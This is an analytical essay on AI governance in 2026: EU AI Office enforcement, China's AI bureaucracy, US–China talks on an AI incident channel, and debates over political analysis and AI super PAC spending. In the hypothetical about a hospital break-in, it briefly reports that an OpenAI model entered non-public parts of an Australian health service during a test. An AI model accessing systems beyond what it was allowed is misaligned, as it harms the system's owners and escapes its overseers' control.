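These experts had no legal authority, but like Dean Ball at the White House, they drafted the text. Under the final code, published in July 2025, developers are expected to assess four kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The most important decision made by individuals at the AI Office may have been whom to appoint, since a panel without anyone worried about loss of control might well have given it less space. The drafters could not demand too much, because companies were free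 not to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has technical staff and can draw on the Commission's legal powers, while in the United States the staff and powers are split between CAISI and the FTC.

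It is too early to say how willing the Commission is to use these powers. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would ordinarily give the Commission five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could not easily escape a fine by stalling. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

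Individuals may have more influence at this stage than they had over the law. The commissioners can decide to fine an American company without the approval of Parliament or a majority of governments. They may worry about retaliation from Trump, and Virkkunen will have a large say in what reaches them. The AI Office is also less independent than its technical role might suggest, since it is part of the Commission, whose president and commissioners set the political priorities.

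### Who governs AI in China

In China the Communist Party sets policy, and the State Council, the government's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, carries it out through ministries and commissions. The seven members of the Party's Politburo Standing Committee, led by Xi, rank above the ministers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from an American nonprofit that works on relations with Asia, profiles the officials it considers most important for AI. They held these posts in mid-2026:

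| Official | Post | Influence over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party leader and president | Can overrule all the others |
| Cai Qi | Xi's chief of staff, Standing Committee member | Sits on the Party commissions for national security and cyberspace |
| Ding Xuexiang | Executive vice premier, Standing Committee member | Oversees science policy, economic planning and public finance |
| He Lifeng | Vice premier | Oversees finance and leads trade talks with the United States |
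| Zhang Guoqing | Vice premier | Oversees industry and state-owned assets |
| Zhuang Rongwen | Head of the Cyberspace Administration | Runs the body that clears generative AI services |

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most direct control over AI companies. Companies must register generative AI services with it if they offer them to the public, and developers of the underlying models must pass a security assessment. No American agency has a comparable power to approve models before release. However, the administration focuses mainly on online content, data and algorithms, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. A model could therefore meet its content requirements and still be dangerous in other ways.

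The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and sets technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and trade measures, though the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, can step in on sensitive matters. Asia Society says this fragmentation is deliberate, and that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior officials so that none of them controls all of it.

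Some of these officials also have power over American policy. Zhang influences the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems. Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. A US licence permits a sale, but Chinese officials can still discourage the purchase.

### What outsiders can see

Nobody publishes a record of what the Standing Committee says about AI. Outsiders can see published rules and drafts, official summaries of meetings, appointments, and which bodies sign each regulation, but they have to infer the rest.

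Comparing a draft with the final rule is one of the better methods. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, acting alone, published draft rules on generative AI. They required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. The final version, in July, instead required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted AI not offered to the public. Seven bodies issued it, including the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. These three, whose job is to develop the economy, seem likely to have argued for softer rules. But companies and academics had objected to the draft too, and the Cyberspace Administration may simply have changed its mind.

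Estimates of an individual's influence are weaker. Asia Society expects Cai to be a key player because he is close to Xi and sits on a commission that passes the Cyberspace Administration's reports to the leadership. That is a sensible inference, but it isn't based on any AI decision that Cai is known to have changed. Applying the same method to Washington in June 2026 would probably have correctly identified Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, as important, but it would have given little warning that her influence over AI would not pass to her successor.

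Xi probably has very large counterfactual influence on the questions he attends to, much as Trump did on chip exports. For the others, we can only list who is well placed to have influence, based on the public evidence.

### The talks on AI safety in 2026

The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to a lasting process. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this to a mismatch between American technical experts, led by the White House's Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center, and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, describes the American delegates as generalists too. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science, planning, cyberspace and industry bodies took part in a supporting role, so the Chinese delegation's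 lack of expertise may be overstated. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the subject when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first made no similar announcement. Scholars at Fudan University pointed out that trade negotiators, rather than diplomats, were now coordinating the AI talks. That gave the talks a channel both governments already used regularly and made Bessent and He Lifeng the lead officials.

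In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. When Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, the agenda covered both AI and trade. The state news agency's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI.

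Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The talks left out chip export controls, and China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

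Trump's public statements that week gave Bessent little support. He told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position did not match its private diplomacy.

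The two leaders nevertheless approved Bessent's idea. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

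On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary did not mention testing.

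Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session that month. Bessent named an agreement on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements, but described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version would let AI choose individual targets once a person had ordered an operation.

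Bessent probably had real influence over the agenda. The Treasury does not normally have a major role in AI policy, and a secretary less interested in AI could have limited the trade talks to trade. He kept this influence after losing the job of AI czar. But he could only make proposals, and the summit statements contain nothing that Trump or Xi had publicly opposed.

### Is the problem a missing institution?

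Before the September talks, Asia Society predicted that they would run into a bureaucratic problem. Neither government has a single body that combines technical knowledge of models, authority over national security, a grasp of industrial policy, diplomatic responsibility and access to the leader. Technical expertise and authority usually belong to different people. Asia Society argued that without better institutions, an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

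On the American side, CAISI has the expertise but lacks the authority. The National Security Agency has more influence in Washington, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. An executive order of June 2026 began to connect these bodies by setting up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that do may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

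The China AI Safety and Development Association, the closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI, is a network of research institutes. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. China's diplomats and trade officials can't give orders to its security services or its army.

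The results so far fit the prediction well. The two governments, neither of which has a settled technical body, have agreed on a channel and a broad principle about human control, but have published none of the details that would require technical judgement.

Suppose an American company's model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. Before Washington could warn Beijing, the company would have to notice the break-in and tell the government, which no federal law requires. Someone would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to tell Beijing about. Bessent's small staff could not easily make that judgement, and CAISI has no announced formal role in the channel. If Beijing discovered the break-in first, it might mistake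 the incident for an attack.

But a lack of political will would have produced much the same result. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he and Xi wanted a working channel, they could each name an official tomorrow to answer the phone. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis without first agreeing on what counted as an emergency. A basic warning system needs much less institutional capacity on both sides than an exchange of testing methods does.

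The institutional explanation has also become less complete since the summer. Jay Clayton is now AI czar, intelligence director and acting cyber director, which is closer to a single point of authority than anything Asia Society found in Washington. Yet Bessent still speaks for the administration on the talks, and Clayton's appointment has not led to a definition of an incident.

Asia Society has some stake in the argument. It took part in a semi-official US–China dialogue in Beijing in August that covered AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), and organisations that arrange such meetings have reason to think more contact between experts will help. But Asia Society made a specific prediction, and did so before the leaders approved the channel.

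Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government will have built a new agency by then. If they still announce who will staff the channel and what it must report, the main obstacle was probably a lack of political will.

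## Should AI safety strategy be built on political analysis?

The US–China talks may lack political will more than anything else, and only a few politicians could supply it. Yet many people who work on AI safety have avoided studying these politicians closely. Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members mostly keep party politics out of their public discussions, which some now argue is a serious mistake.

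### The argument, premise by premise

1. Individual politicians may be the most important single actors in the governance of AI.
2. Norms of nonpartisanship discourage people in effective altruism and AI safety from discussing those politicians in public.
3. As a result, the community has a poor model of how the US government will behave.
4. AI safety strategies depend on what the US government does, so many of them rest on that poor model.

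The first premise is modest enough to accept. Trump personally decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, whereas Ted Cruz's objection to Mark Warner's safety bill probably changed almost nothing. Telling such cases apart requires the political analysis the argument calls for.

The argument for the second premise is that members of the movement defer a good deal to its senior figures. If those figures never mention politics, other members and newcomers reading the movement's websites conclude that it isn't a priority. Some people discuss politicians in private, but nobody else can check their reasoning or build on it. This argument is plausible, though the evidence is mostly personal observation. Even 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the same movement, lists committees in its guide but not their members.

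Foreign aid is the main example for the third premise. The Trump administration's cuts in 2025 surprised most people in the movement, even though global health had always been one of its main causes. In September 2024, one member estimated, after an hour or two of research, that a Harris presidency would give about $16 billion more in aid over a full term than a second Trump presidency. The estimate was right that aid would be lower under Trump, but it assumed he would return to his earlier spending levels, so it did not show how sudden the cuts would be.

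People who make this argument still want most of the community to stay nonpartisan. They would like a few members to analyse politicians openly, without claiming to speak for everyone, and a few more funders to pay for such research. They also want committed Republicans and committed Democrats to argue for AI safety inside their own parties. That would be difficult because the movement's members lean heavily towards one side.

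### Thinking about larger forces

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a broader case for what he calls sociopolitical thinking. He argues that a small movement can sensibly back many long shots, because a failure does little damage and a success may be enormous. But a movement that can influence national policy can also do great harm, so the direction of its influence matters as much as the size. Ngo cites environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks made climate change worse. He can imagine AI safety advocates doing something similar, for instance by supporting rules that obstruct safety research or put control of AI in too few hands.

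Ngo wants people to look for the forces that will shape politics over decades. He suggests the growing rewards that technology gives to exceptional talent and the growth of bureaucracy. Such a theory could help someone choose a cause or career, but it can't help a lobbyist decide which senator to call. It is also hard to test. Ngo told his audience not to believe his model but to come up with a better one, and he later marked one of the statistics behind it as incorrect.

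### What a poor model looks like

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, criticises safety groups' strategy in more detail in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. Leicht argues that the methods of 2023 stopped working because politicians changed. In 2023 they knew they didn't understand AI, so the experts who explained it could also suggest what to do about it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met such experts repeatedly, then founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. By early 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

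Leicht described three things that could make politicians act, and thought AI safety lacked all of them. Voters might care enough to choose candidates on the issue, a major party might adopt it, or the policy might be easy enough to support that both parties would pass it quietly. He advised safety groups not to rename their cause "AI security" while asking for the same things, and not to seek quick wins in state legislatures that would associate them with unpopular regulation.

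The diagnosis was good for its time, but the advice about states now looks mistaken. SB 53 and the state laws that followed it became the model for the safety rules in Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's Great American AI Act.

Leicht liked that draft, and his later essay, *The Flood*, criticises the safety groups that attacked it. He says they had bet solely on getting a better deal by holding together a very broad alliance against preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against Trahan didn't discuss the draft's safety rules, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that politicians who might trade preemption for safety rules will see such advertisements and keep quiet.

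That drawback is real but hard to measure, because a member who decides not to cosponsor a bill leaves no record. The bet looks better than it did in the summer, because Trahan has since come to support letting states set stricter rules and her party has won both chambers. However, the groups' efforts still have not produced a federal law.

### Studying, lobbying and backing candidates

People on both sides of this debate tend to conflate three activities: studying what politicians want and can do, lobbying officials to act differently, and helping candidates win office. American charities can study politicians freely and lobby within limits, but the law forbids them to support or oppose candidates.

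Studying politicians is worthwhile if it improves any decision, including a decision to stay out of politics. Lobbying makes sense only if an official is open to persuasion and has the power to act. Funding a candidate makes sense only if the money can change the result and the candidate would act differently from whoever would otherwise win. The case for studying politicians can therefore be strong even if the case for funding their campaigns is weak.

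### Objections and replies

**Political attention and money are very unevenly spread.** Parties, companies and donors already spend vast sums on American politics, so a small community has good reason to stay out of famous races, where it can add little. But while AI groups spent more than $20 million on one House primary in 2026, nobody has publicly identified the 11 Republican senators who might vote to override a veto of an AI safety bill.

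**Political analysis can help people prepare for an outcome even if they can't change it.** A perfect forecast of the aid cuts might not have prevented them. Effective altruism's main funder was among the ten largest donors of the 2024 election cycle, and Trump still won. But with contingency plans, charities might have kept more of the American HIV programme running.

Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes three options for AI safety advocates. They can try to raise interest, find policies that also serve goals governments already have (such as preparing for cyberattacks), or draft proposals for when interest returns. She recommends all three. Political analysis can help advocates decide how much effort to put into each in a given year.

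**Naming politicians polarises the issue.** Gun control shows the danger of polarisation. Americans treated it largely as a matter of crime and public safety until activists took over the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention and turned it into a question of rights and identity. If one party came to oppose AI safety in the same way, every future AI safety law would depend on the other party winning elections.

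Voters haven't divided along party lines over AI yet. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute found about three people concerned about AI for every one excited, and about ten in favour of mandatory safety standards for every one who wanted no regulation, with negligible differences between the parties. In another poll, 51% of voters either saw no difference between the parties on AI or didn't care, compared with about 20% on immigration or crime. Members of Congress are much further apart, as the NOTUS survey showed. Voters often follow their own party's politicians, so their agreement may not last.

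One reader of Ngo's work argues that attention brings polarisation, since almost any prominent issue becomes partisan in the American electoral system. If so, silence about politicians would at best delay the problem. But bipartisan bills such as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's show that AI is still far from fully polarised, and an endorsement from a leading safety group could speed up the process. An analysis that applies the same method to both parties and endorses nobody carries much less risk.

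**Safety groups should take no position on issues outside their cause.** Climate campaigners had a universal message, but climate change became partisan anyway. Fossil fuel companies worked for decades to portray it as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by campaigning on unrelated issues. On this view, safety advocates should work on the political issues their goals require, such as chip controls and treaties, and keep their other opinions to themselves.

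Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues nearly the opposite. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, and a 2025 poll found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the movement needs allies who care about jobs, children and data centres. Leicht replies that such a coalition would drop existential risk when it started bargaining. The campaign against Trahan's draft partly supports him, because the alliance put state powers ahead of mandatory audits. But a similarly broad alliance had helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

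Analysts can leave arguments about issues other than AI to advocates. They may need to know what a senator wants on those issues, in case she would trade her vote on AI for it, but they don't need views of their own.

**Seeking influence provokes distrust.** Ngo (2024) points out in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, and favours those who share its concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants power for good reasons, so they resist it. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, reportedly over his past at Anthropic, may be an example of this resistance.

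Ngo recommends work that people will see as legitimate, such as informing the public. He also suggests caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He thinks advocates should stop seeing it as their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because that leads them to try to control other people. Forecasts published with their methods would be much easier to defend than a private file on senators' weaknesses, which would look terrible if it leaked.

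Political analysis is worth doing even if technical work and companies matter more. Companies build the models, and making them safe takes technical work, but officials affect how much time researchers have and whether companies must use what they discover. The Commerce Department effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and the freedom companies otherwise have also results from decisions in Washington. Most people with technical skills should probably keep using them, but a handful of political analysts would take very little away from technical research.

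### What the money bought in 2026

The 2026 elections were the first big test of backing candidates based on their positions on AI. Much of the money came from super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

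The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind Public First (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

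Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition may have little practical effect, since a nonprofit can pay its staff from one donation and spend another on campaigns. Early on, the safety side spent more than the groups favouring faster development, with nearly $28 million against $22 million by late June (Fortune, 2026).

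The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and by Sledge's count 42% of it went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. According to Sataua, whose figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in a Democratic House primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher will probably vote on most AI bills much as Bores would have. The safety side lost a specialist who could have written bills, but the effect on votes in Congress looks small given that the networks spent more than $20 million on the race.

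By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries had won and only one had lost, according to CNBC. However, win rates can be very misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined a cryptocurrency network that claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

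The AI networks grew cautious after June. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table combines amounts from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the two sources' figures differ in places.

| Race | Spending for lighter regulation | Spending for stronger safeguards | Winner |
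|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
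| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, over an independent |

The side for stronger safeguards got the result it wanted in three of its five races, and the other side did in one of its four. But Democrats won all six contests against Republicans, whichever candidate the AI super PACs supported. The national swing to the Democrats explains these results better than anything the super PACs did.

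Their money may even have hurt in South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters elsewhere rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending also seems to have affected politicians who received none of it. Leicht reports that the fight over Bores led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no stand on AI, which would hurt safety groups more than an industry that is mostly content with the status quo. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who supported safety rules were still speaking out after the June primaries. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, so candidates in 2028 have reason to keep its spending in mind.

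### The 2028 presidential primaries

The next presidential election could matter much more than any seat in Congress. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) argues that a president who sincerely worried about AI could slow its development and impose safety measures, largely without Congress. Because voters dislike AI, both nominees will probably sound cautious by the general election. Voters would therefore have to choose between sincere and insincere candidates in the primaries, where neither party will have an incumbent. Herd wants people to find or persuade suitable candidates by the end of 2027.

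The claim about presidential power is well founded, as Anthropic's case shows, but the claim about voters is weaker. A reader objected that very few people name AI when pollsters ask which issue matters most to them, so it is unlikely to decide many primary votes. Herd agreed that this is true now but expects job losses or serious incidents to change it, much as opinion on COVID changed within weeks in early 2020.

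Finding a candidate is harder still. Another reader reviewed the leading contenders, using betting market odds. JD Vance, at 22%, follows AI closely but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Marco Rubio, at 13%, has said almost nothing about it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also at 13%, has proposed halting data centre construction but considers AI a bubble. Jon Ossoff, at 11%, has pressed for screening of synthetic DNA orders to reduce the risk of AI-designed bioweapons, though his wider aims are unclear. Gavin Newsom, at 9%, has vetoed one frontier safety bill and signed another.

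The same reader estimated a more than 80% chance that the next president will be one of the 10 to 20 best-known contenders. Briefing those contenders in both parties therefore looks like a better use of money than promoting an outsider. Briefing is closer to lobbying than to backing a candidate, and it would also avoid a repeat of the Bores race, in which spending by each side prompted spending by the other.

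### What an analysis team would do

A team of four or five people could begin with a few dozen officials. For each official, the team would record the office's legal powers, the likely replacement, the official's position on specific proposals, how much they care, and whose advice they trust. Every entry needs a date and a source because influence can change quickly. Susie Wiles's influence over AI, for example, disappeared within days of the election.

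Before a safety group launched a campaign, the team would identify who had to agree, who was pivotal and what would happen if nothing passed. It would also prepare for likely changes. For example, if Maria Cantwell takes over the Commerce Committee in January, the group should already know which bill it wants her to schedule first and which Republicans might support it. The team should include people who have worked for each party, and it should not report to the group's lobbyists or fundraisers, who have an incentive to believe their own bill will pass.

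Political forecasts need probabilities, deadlines and clear rules for deciding who was right. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) shows both the value of public forecasts and the trouble with vague ones. Early in the year, Leicht correctly predicted that Congress would remain deadlocked until the midterms, that Bores would lose, and that supporters of preemption would try to attach it to child safety rules. He was less accurate about the executive branch. He expected little else to happen in AI policy before the midterms, but the administration forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and negotiated the Joint Commitment.

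Leicht next forecasts that a chance to pass an AI law will open soon after the new Congress meets and close as the presidential primaries begin, around late 2027. He also thinks Trump would probably sign such a law. Since "probably" could mean 55% or 90%, nobody will be able to score that forecast precisely.

The usual measure for forecasts with numbers is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

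The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave Bores a 60% chance of losing would score 0.16 on that question, and someone who said 90% would score 0.01.

A good score can still be too easy to get. Suppose Congress considers 20 AI bills and passes one. A forecaster who gives every bill a 5% chance scores 0.048, which looks impressive but shows no ability to tell the bills apart. A better analyst gives 60% to the bill that passes, 30% to one that fails and 2% to each of the other 18. Her score is 0.013. Comparing the two shows how much she added:

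skill = 1 − (0.013 / 0.048) ≈ 0.73

Her error was about 73% lower than the simple forecaster's. This comparison guards against the mistake White found in the cryptocurrency network's win rate, where easy cases hid a mediocre record on the hard ones.

Major AI bills are too rare to test anyone's forecasts quickly, so the team should also forecast smaller events, such as who will cosponsor a bill by March or whether a committee will hold a markup by June. Some of its most important judgements, such as what Congress would have done under a different committee chair, can't be scored because nobody can observe the outcome. The team can still check the evidence behind such a judgement, including what the likely replacement has said and how that person later votes.

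Even accurate forecasts justify their cost only if they change what people do. Before each major forecast, the team should write down what the people who will use it currently plan to do, and later check whether they did anything differently. If a year of accurate forecasts changes nobody's plans, the money would probably do more good in technical research.
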